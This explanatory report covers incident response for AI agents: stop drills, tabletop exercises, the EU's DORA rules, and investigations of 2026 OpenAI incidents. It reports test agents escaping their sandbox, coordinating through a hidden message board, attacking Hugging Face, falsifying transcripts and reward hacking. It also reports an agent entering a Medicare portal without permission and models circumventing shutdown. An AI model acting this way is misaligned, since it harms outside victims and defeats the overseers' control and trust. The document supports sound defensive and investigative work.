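Agents in a stop drill normally do routine work and have no reason to avoid stopping, so the drill doesn't show how an agent that resisted would behave. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that in tests Palisade Research published in May 2025, most models complied with a shutdown mechanism, but some OpenAI models sometimes circumvented it.

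If a drill with cooperative agents ended because the bank refused their requests, the result is more likely to hold for uncooperative agents than if the agents stopped because a message told them to. The bank's refusal depends much less on what the agents are trying to do. Engineers can test this by replacing one agent with a simple program that ignores the message and requests a payment every second until it has been refused for an hour. This would show whether repeated requests eventually get through. The program wouldn't look for another login or ask another agent for help, so engineers would need a red-team run to find out whether a real agent would.

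Only a drill on the live system can reveal differences between that system and the working copy, such as an extra scheduled job. But a live drill may leave a batch half finished or disable an unrelated program that someone connected to the revoked login years ago. The wholesaler also might not be able to restore access before the hauliers need paying.

The wholesaler can reduce these risks by starting with one agent on a quiet afternoon, with a few small payments and a clerk ready to take over. It should decide beforehand what would end the drill early, such as a missed supplier payment. It should also have a second way into the bank's system that doesn't depend on the login it will revoke.

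Retiring an agent is a good opportunity for a live drill, because nobody needs the agent to start again. The Australian Government's *Decommission* statement, part of its technical standard for AI, already includes securely shutting down individual agents when an agency retires a system. When the wholesaler retires its old payment agents, it could time the shutdown, then try their logins again a week later.

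## How were the facts of the 2026 OpenAI incidents established?

Investigators established what OpenAI's agents did mostly from logs and transcripts, and inferred why from the agents' written reasoning. Most public information about OpenAI staff's decisions comes from the company itself. Both the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 involved long delays. A tabletop exercise might have exposed some of them, but others arose because nobody had noticed what the agents were doing.

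### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them instead found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Reports by OpenAI and METR give these main dates:

- Around 26 May: An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
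- 27 June: A security tool flags suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop.
- 5 July: After a shared internal service fails, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents set up a new message board.
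- 11 July: Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- 19 July: An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are breaking into its own infrastructure.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day.

OpenAI's responders linked their agents' activity to the breach at Hugging Face by comparing records. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had found these matching traces separately, which leaves little doubt that they were investigating the same attack.

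### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers from the company's own logs. These logs recorded what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, but not the reasoning the agents had written at OpenAI.

OpenAI had the transcripts and its own logs. In a disclosure first published in July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

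Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Redwood published the same report as METR, so its version isn't separate confirmation.

OpenAI gave these investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had encrypted the model and withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

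Cutting off access to the model was a sensible way to contain it, but this prevented re-runs, so METR couldn't measure how often the agents would repeat their behavior. OpenAI kept the model's files, so someone could still run those tests in a safer environment. OpenAI's later experiments with its production harness don't provide that measurement, because the company doesn't name the model it tested.

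OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated the incident, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

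METR's work therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff did, including the decision on 27 June not to stop the run. OpenAI's admission that staff made this decision is more believable because it is embarrassing for the company. The account may still leave out what the on-call staff knew at the time or why they thought the run could continue.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its choices about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive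 terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the board that investigates US transport accidents.

### Findings and the methods behind them

None of the findings below came from a re-run.

| Finding | Evidence and method | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Logs and files at both companies | Very far, since separate records agree |
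| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Transcripts; a text search for the board's address matched 1,196 | A good estimate, though agents also communicated in other places |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board; software sorted 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | A good estimate, unless agents deleted some entries |
| About 700 joined the attack | Transcripts; a language model looked for signs of taking part | Approximate, as people checked only some of the results |
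| They mainly wanted to learn how the test marked their work | The agents' written reasoning; a language model labelled the motives of 100 agents | Plausible but uncertain |
| Tasks that couldn't be solved encouraged cheating | Test results compared with the tasks discussed on the board | A strong association, but no re-run has tested the cause |
| Staff decided on 27 June not to stop the run | OpenAI's own account | Believable, but METR didn't check it |

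METR used interviews mostly to understand how OpenAI had compiled the data and how its researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour. The main numbers did not come from the interviews.

By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they tried to trace random messages from the board to the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, then ran a larger check and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

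For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by the simple text search. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and they identified the likely author of most of the rest. They also found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If METR had stopped after two visits, it would have based its report on a minority of the attack.

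An ordinary company can use the same check. After an incident, the wholesaler could pick 50 payments at random from the bank's list and look for the agent's own record of each. If it found only 15, it would know that the agent's trajectories were badly incomplete before drawing conclusions from them.

The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the searching and classifying, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time. In one case, an attacking agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

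The timing of events is uncertain too, because the transcripts didn't record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew over a day, but determining which of two agents acted first would require better records.

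### Disagreement about the motive

The published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would let them pass their test. OpenAI similarly says in its technical report that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that marked their work) operated.

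METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons each agent gave, and an agent could have several. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their fellow agents. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to inspect these labels closely, and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

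Another reason to prefer METR's account is that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the code that served as proof of success. They had something to submit, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many of them would therefore have gained more from learning how the scorer worked than from finding solutions.

The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the code, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. The transcripts show what the agents believed about the scorer, but to tell that this belief was false, investigators also needed to know how OpenAI had configured the test.

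Hugging Face's staff could judge the motive only from the agents' actions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, which would fit either motive.

The disagreement affects which precautions would work. If the agents were trying to find answers, developers could make this behavior less likely by keeping answers off the internet. If they were trying to fool the scorer, that would help much less, and telling the agents plainly how the scorer worked might help more.

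OpenAI has better evidence about what made the agents start cheating. In its own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. If difficulty had made no difference, those tasks would have made up about 22% of the tasks discussed on the message board, but they made up 93%. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI could test directly whether impossible tasks caused the cheating by repairing some of them and seeing whether agents working on them stop looking for ways to cheat.

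### What the investigators couldn't determine

METR couldn't explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Reading OpenAI's records of its computing jobs might settle the question. The stoppage matters because the attack had already shrunk by the time Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and nobody can tell how far it would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

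The investigators also couldn't rule out tampering with the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and thinks significant changes are unlikely.

METR's remit did not cover how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the agents' surroundings had increased as training went on, sometimes because such behaviour earned a reward. No outsider has published a check of that account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation would examine which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

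### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. This is the delay that TechRadar's contributor mentions. An Australian parliamentary hearing considered the incident in October, and OpenAI has admitted that its response was "not good enough".

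Depending on the day in August when OpenAI discovered the access, 44 to 74 days passed before anyone at the company knew about it, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the company told the Australian government. Even if OpenAI had told the government on the day of discovery, the government would have heard at least six weeks after the access happened.

No decision about notification could have shortened the first part, because nobody knew there was anything to report. A tabletop exercise could at most have led someone to ask whether OpenAI would notice an agent entering a government website. To find out, engineers could have had an agent make a harmless but forbidden request to a company-owned website and checked whether an alarm went off.

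A tabletop exercise would have been more likely to expose the second part. Suppose a facilitator had told OpenAI's managers that one of their agents had entered a foreign health portal two months earlier, and that nobody yet knew what it had seen. The managers would have had to decide whether to notify the government immediately or wait for more facts, who could approve the message, and which agency should receive it. They could also have set a deadline for notification, and the record of a later incident would show whether they met it.

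OpenAI may have spent some of those 10 to 40 days finding out what the agent had done. Neither the dates nor the "not good enough" admission shows whether it was slow to investigate, slow to decide, or both. A functional exercise could measure how long the investigation takes by giving analysts an old transcript and timing them until they have enough facts for a first notice.

OpenAI told Hugging Face much more quickly, on the same day it made the connection. But Hugging Face already knew about the breach and had announced it, so OpenAI had less to gain by waiting.

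### Which delays could a tabletop have exposed?

The table sorts the delays in both incidents by what would have had to change. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested any of these alternatives.

| Delay | Length | Apparent cause | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym kept running after the alert of 27 June | 8 days, until OpenAI took the affected service offline | A decision | A tabletop |
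| Leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board | Over a month after a team first saw one | Information that didn't reach them in a useful form | A tabletop that included the team |
| No alert led OpenAI to the agents on the new board | 11 days, from 8 to 19 July | Weak detection | Playback and red-team runs against the monitors |
| OpenAI didn't connect Hugging Face's breach with its own agents | 4 days, from 16 to 20 July | Unclear | A tabletop to raise the question; a log search to answer it |
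| OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare access | 44 to 74 days | Weak detection | A planted request |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia | 10 to 40 days | Slow decisions, slow fact-finding or both | A tabletop and a functional exercise |

A good question could have helped OpenAI in the four days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. In a tabletop exercise on a similar case, a facilitator could have asked the players whether their own agents might be the attackers, and who would check. An answer on 17 July would have come too late for Hugging Face, but it might have let OpenAI stop ExploitGym before agents got further into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

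The decision on 27 June looks like the clearest case for a tabletop exercise. Responders had already traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the improvised message board, so detection had worked. They seem to have lacked a rule about when such behaviour should stop a run. Under the rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

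Managers can agree on a rule like that in an afternoon, but that doesn't ensure staff will follow it, as OpenAI's confused response to the failed automatic stop in September showed.

Even a better decision on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, repaired the known weakness, and restarted its evaluations two days later. Within two days of the restart, agents had exploited a different, previously unknown weakness. If staff had stopped the run in June, they might have made the same repair and restarted a week earlier. A controlled red-team run against the rebuilt service before the restart would have been more likely to find the remaining weakness, although it could also have missed it.

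A tabletop exercise might also have endorsed the wrong decision. ExploitGym measures how well agents can attack software, so a group discussing the alert in June might well have regarded some scanning as normal. Staff who later faced the same alert for real would then have been more confident about letting the run continue.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because readers now know which alerts came before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had received that spring and how many were harmless. If 200 had been harmless, stopping the run each time would have been disruptive.

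The incident was hard to foresee. One of the METR report's investigators, who studies such risks for a living, called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a post on Planned Obsolescence. But an OpenAI team had seen a small version of the message board in May. If someone from that team had helped write a tabletop scenario in June, it might have been close enough to the real incident to be useful. The choice of participants could therefore have mattered more than the facilitator's imagination.

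OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety before July, but it didn't say in its technical report whether staff had rehearsed it. The incident is weak evidence that they should have rehearsed the plan if they hadn't, or that rehearsing didn't help if they had.

Both incidents also happened at one company within a month of each other, so the same habits and gaps in monitoring may have contributed to both. They became public because something went wrong. An exercise that led another company to stop a run in time would probably never have made the news, so these cases can't show how often exercises work.

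## How should discussion and testing be combined?

An organisation can hold a tabletop exercise, test the technical assumptions that participants relied on, and then repeat the exercise with the measured results. Engineers learn from the discussion which facts matter to a decision, and testing keeps managers from basing that decision on false assumptions. Researchers haven't compared this cycle with either method alone, so the case for it is based on each method's strengths and weaknesses.

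### The cycle

1. Hold a tabletop exercise on one incident and record every decision.
2. For each decision, ask what would have to be true for it to work, and write down every answer about a system or about how fast someone can act.
3. Estimate how much harm would follow if each assumption were wrong, and how likely that is. Rank the assumptions by both.
4. Test the top ones, using the cheapest method that could prove them wrong.
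5. Repeat the tabletop with the same people, using the measured values as injects.

The second step, listing the group's assumptions, is harder than it looks because people rarely mention what they all take for granted. The companies whose test environments turned out to have internet access in 2026 might never have listed "the sandbox is isolated" as an assumption. An engineer who wasn't at the session should read the notes and add any missing assumptions.

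For the third step, how someone knows something is a better guide to the chance of error than how confident they sound. One rough rule is to put that chance at 10% if somebody tried it in the past month, 25% if they read it in a manual or settings file, and 50% if they only believe it. These percentages are a convention, but using them helps keep people from treating an engineer's untested hunch as established fact.

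### One pass at the wholesaler

In the ten-past-two scenario, the wholesaler's staff expected to cut off the payment agents after 22 minutes and 440 payments. That estimate and their plan relied on at least five assumptions. The table ranks each assumption by the number of extra payments someone would have to check if it were wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Extra payments | Chance of error | Product |
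|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm alerts the person on call within 6 minutes | Nobody notices until a supplier rings at 07:40 | 6,480 | 25% (read in the settings) | 1,620 |
| Revoking the bank login stops payments within a minute | Payments continue for up to an hour | 1,180 | 50% (believed) | 590 |
| The bank's night desk can hold queued payments | All 440 payments leave before anyone can check them | 440 | 50% (believed) | 220 |
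| The scheduler won't restart halted agents | They run for another 30 minutes | 600 | 25% (read in the manual) | 150 |
| The person on call can log in from home | She needs an hour to reach the IT manager | 1,200 | 10% (tried last month) | 120 |

The ranking is only a starting point. A phone call would settle the question about the night desk, so someone should make it today even though two other assumptions rank higher. The company should also test any assumption it couldn't survive being wrong about, however unlikely the error. One example is "The agents can't delete our backups," which proved false at PocketOS.

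Suppose the wholesaler tests the top two. Playback shows the monitor raises an alarm within a minute. But in an unannounced exercise, the person on call sees the alarm 14 minutes later because her phone silences notifications at night. The decision takes another 15 minutes, and the stop drill showed a further delay of 11 minutes, so the agents run for 41 minutes and make 820 payments.

The second tabletop can then begin with this inject:

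*02:25. The alarm went off at 02:11 and you have just seen it. The agents have made 300 payments. If you revoke their bank login now, payments may continue for another 11 minutes.*

The players no longer need to argue about whether revocation is immediate, so they can look for something faster. Someone may suggest blocking the company's connection to the bank at the firewall, which doesn't depend on the login. That could save ten minutes, but the clerks use the same connection for urgent payments, so managers have to decide whether they can do without it. Nobody has tested the block either, so it goes on the next list of assumptions.

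The team can fix the silenced phone without another discussion. Someone should change the setting and repeat the unannounced exercise on several nights, because one response time doesn't reliably predict the next. The facilitator can then use the slowest time as the inject.

The wholesaler should date each result and repeat the affected tests whenever the agent changes. It can stop working on a scenario when no remaining assumption would change a decision if proved wrong.

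### Who can run what

The wholesaler can run most of these tests because it operates the agents, but it couldn't do everything the model's developer could. A victim of somebody else's agent could do much less.

| | Model developer | Company that rents the model | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually holds | The model's weights and, for agents it runs itself, their trajectories | Logs of its own systems, and of the harness if it runs one | Logs of its own systems |
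| Can do alone | Playback, exact-version re-runs, red-team runs and stop drills | Playback if it has the trajectory; re-runs and red-team runs on whatever version the vendor offers; stop drills on its own access | Search its logs and check whether its own alarms would have caught the intrusion |
| Needs from others | The victim's logs, to learn what the agent's actions did | The old model version and the vendor's records | Notice that something happened, with times, accounts and addresses |

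A company that rents a complete agent, including its harness, may have even fewer records than the table suggests. TechRadar's contributor points out that the trajectory of a vendor-hosted agent is on the vendor's computers. The customer has only the logs of the systems the agent used, such as its own accounting software.

Developers also have incomplete information. They can see what an agent requested, but often only the organisation that received the request can see its effects. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators needed records from both companies to be sure they were looking at the same event.

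Any organisation can hold a tabletop exercise, whatever records it has, which may explain why organisations without technical access rely on discussion. But however many exercises a victim holds, it still can't find out why the agent attacked it without that access.

### What contracts and information sharing would have to supply

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project hosted by the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework divides responsibility between providers, who build models and agents or host access to them, and consumers, who build applications on them or use them. Providers should make the model robust, secure the computers that run it and build in standard safeguards. Consumers should control the prompts, filter the application's inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

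A consumer can't investigate an incident without suitable records. CoSAI says investigators need the system prompt, the user's prompts, the model's settings, its raw output and a log of every external function it used. The raw output matters because the model may not produce it again. Since storage is limited, the guide advises deciding during system design which records to keep. But its passage on dividing responsibility doesn't specify whether the provider or the consumer must keep these records, and doesn't mention outside victims.

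The wholesaler's contract with its vendor could fill the first gap. It would need to cover:

- access to the exact model version for a fixed period after an incident
- prompts, settings, outputs and tool calls in a form that the wholesaler can export
- prompt notice when the vendor or another customer finds a similar fault
- the vendor's participation in a yearly stop drill
- the price of the vendor's help during an incident

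Each clause should match something the wholesaler plans to do. Audit rights are of little use to a company if nobody there can read the records. The contract should also say how the vendor will protect suppliers' details. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

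CoSAI warns that an attacker may also target an AI model used to analyse records, and suggests running it in an isolated environment. For example, if the wholesaler uses a model to analyse the exported records, hidden text in a forged invoice that misled the payment agent could also mislead the model when it reads the agent's logs.

An outside victim usually has no contract with the company whose agent reached it. According to TechRadar's contributor, about half of the incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the October practices weren't mainly for them. The practices do tell developers to notify affected parties, which is the help victims need most. But the criticism is fair because the practices are voluntary and notice may come too late.

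The contributor suggests that potential victims prepare for such a notice by making themselves easy for AI developers to find and contact. The wholesaler could hold a half-hour tabletop that starts with an email from a developer whose agent entered its supplier website four months ago. Players would discuss whom to tell and what to ask the developer. Afterwards, someone could send a test message to the company's published security address and try to retrieve the website's logs from the week of the imagined entry. If the message went unread or the logs were gone, the company might not be able to act on what the players had decided.

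Victims would also benefit from what other organisations have learned. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is a set of workshop slides about the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The slides distinguish three activities: continuous sharing among companies, researchers and governments; formal reporting to an authority; and containing an incident. They warn that a duty to report is not a substitute for the ability to respond.

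The slides also advise against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Developers have an interest in longer deadlines, but a victim needs to start saving its logs immediately. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would serve both. EU financial law already takes this approach, with an initial notification to the authorities and later reports.

### What finance already requires

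The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, combines frequent tests of plans with occasional attacks on live systems. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (European Central Bank, 2025).

The text from the Council of the EU requires financial firms to test their response and recovery plans at least yearly, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest must include cyberattack scenarios and switches to backup systems. They must also test their crisis communication plans. The list of possible tests includes technical methods such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and "scenario-based tests", a phrase broad enough to cover some discussions.

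Selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The usual method comes from ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The name stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, and the ECB and the EU's national central banks first published it in 2018. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. A small control team at the firm agrees on the scope. The firm's defenders don't know about the test.
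2. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and the study forms the basis for attack scenarios.
3. A red team carries out the scenarios against the firm's live systems, staff and procedures.
4. The firm and the testers agree on what to fix, and the authority receives a summary.

Under the framework, nobody passes or fails the test, and the purpose is to learn about strengths and weaknesses. This gives participants less reason to hide mistakes. Following the framework is one way to run the test that DORA requires, but only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, according to the ECB guide.

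Several parts of this system would suit AI agents. Testing without warning shows whether anyone responds to an alarm at night. DORA requires all but the smallest firms to use independent testers, who may be employees, and to check that any weaknesses found have been fully fixed. A firm must also use lessons from the live tests and from real incidents in its risk assessment, much as the wholesaler uses measured values in its second tabletop.

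DORA also requires contracts for computing services to oblige the supplier to help during an incident related to the service, either at no extra cost or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in the live tests and allow inspections and audits. If a test might affect the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can share a single test. Twenty small companies that rent the same payment agent could likewise ask the vendor for one joint stop drill, but DORA wouldn't apply to them, and a large vendor could refuse.

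Other parts wouldn't transfer well. Threat intelligence describes people who have attacked before, but a control incident has no attacker. The nearest equivalents would be red-team results and transcripts of earlier agent incidents, but these cover a much shorter period and may come from models that vendors have since replaced.

Three years is also too long for agents. AISI's supply-chain tests gave very different results for successive models, so a company would learn almost nothing about the agent it uses today from a three-year-old test result. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial supervisor, says firms should test regularly and also after larger system changes, upgrades and incidents, which would be a better rule for agents.

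Testing on live systems needs the most caution. The ECB warns that even human testers can crash or damage systems and lose or disclose data. A human red team can understand an order to stop and usually has good reasons to obey it, but an agent provoked into misbehaving may not understand the order or have any reason to obey. The wholesaler could test its alarms, staff and credentials on the live system with harmless agents, and keep any attempt to provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox.

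Finally, a live exercise every few years can't replace the hundreds of sandboxed runs needed to estimate how often an agent misbehaves.

### Where official work stands

NIST published its report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. Its announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work, including revising SP 800-61, the incident response guidance by Nelson and colleagues. NIST also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities.

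MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering splitting the revision into a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This resembles the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon presented in May. The division makes sense for writing guidance, but responders may not know which part they need. The changed bank details at the wholesaler would probably belong in Part A if a forged invoice caused them, and in Part B if the agent misread a footer. At 02:25 nobody knows which happened, so the two parts would need to recommend compatible first steps.

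NIST also plans a community of interest in which organisations can exchange lessons. MeriTalk reports that tabletop exercises could help this group find gaps in the guidance. Separately, Task Group 8 of the NIST AI Consortium would bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents to discuss monitoring and containment. If both groups only hold discussions, somebody else will have to test the assumptions they produce. The community of interest could publish the assumptions from each exercise and ask members to report which ones failed.

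NIST is also considering new guidance on logs and information sharing, which could help companies decide what evidence to ask vendors for. The road map has no deadlines, so a company that rents agents now shouldn't wait for the guidance.

Victims might gain more from a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September. According to ExecutiveGov, it would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. If Congress passed the bill and the board had the authority to obtain records, it could help victims learn what happened inside a developer's systems.

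*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would improve AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, just behind specifications for high-quality red-teaming. Neither was in the top ten for importance, where sharing information about incidents ranked second.

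Three of the twelve authors behind these rankings have a financial interest because they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and ran several of the evaluations that reached real organisations in 2026. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for signs of bias. The review makes deliberate distortion less likely, but the rankings are still a small group's opinions rather than measurements of what works.

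### Starting small

Published costs for live tests are hard to find. The ECB cites cost and resources as the reason for three-year intervals but gives no figure, and the FMA calls the tests "very resource-intensive". The illustrative staff hours below give a rough idea of what a first pass would cost the wholesaler.

| Activity | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Two-hour tabletop with six people | 12 hours |
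| Listing assumptions, reading settings and calling the bank | 4 hours |
| Playback of one trajectory | 8 hours |
| Building a working copy and running a stop drill | 32 hours |
| One-hour second tabletop with six people | 6 hours |
| Total | 62 hours |

At $75 an hour, this would come to $4,650, and the working copy accounts for about half. A company that can't afford the full amount yet could do the first two rows for $1,200 and would probably still find something to fix.

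CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with different scenarios. It also lists technical drills that measure response times, but doesn't say how often to run them. A company could therefore follow the schedule by holding four discussions a year and no drills. The company would do better to hold two tabletops on the same scenario, with tests in between, and then choose another scenario.

Small exercises can't show how a bank, a vendor and several customers would cope together, so some organisations will eventually need larger ones. But the ECB designed its framework for firms whose technology management is already mature. If a company's on-call phone silences alarms at night, the company would learn nearly as much from a test call at 2 a.m. as from a hired red team.
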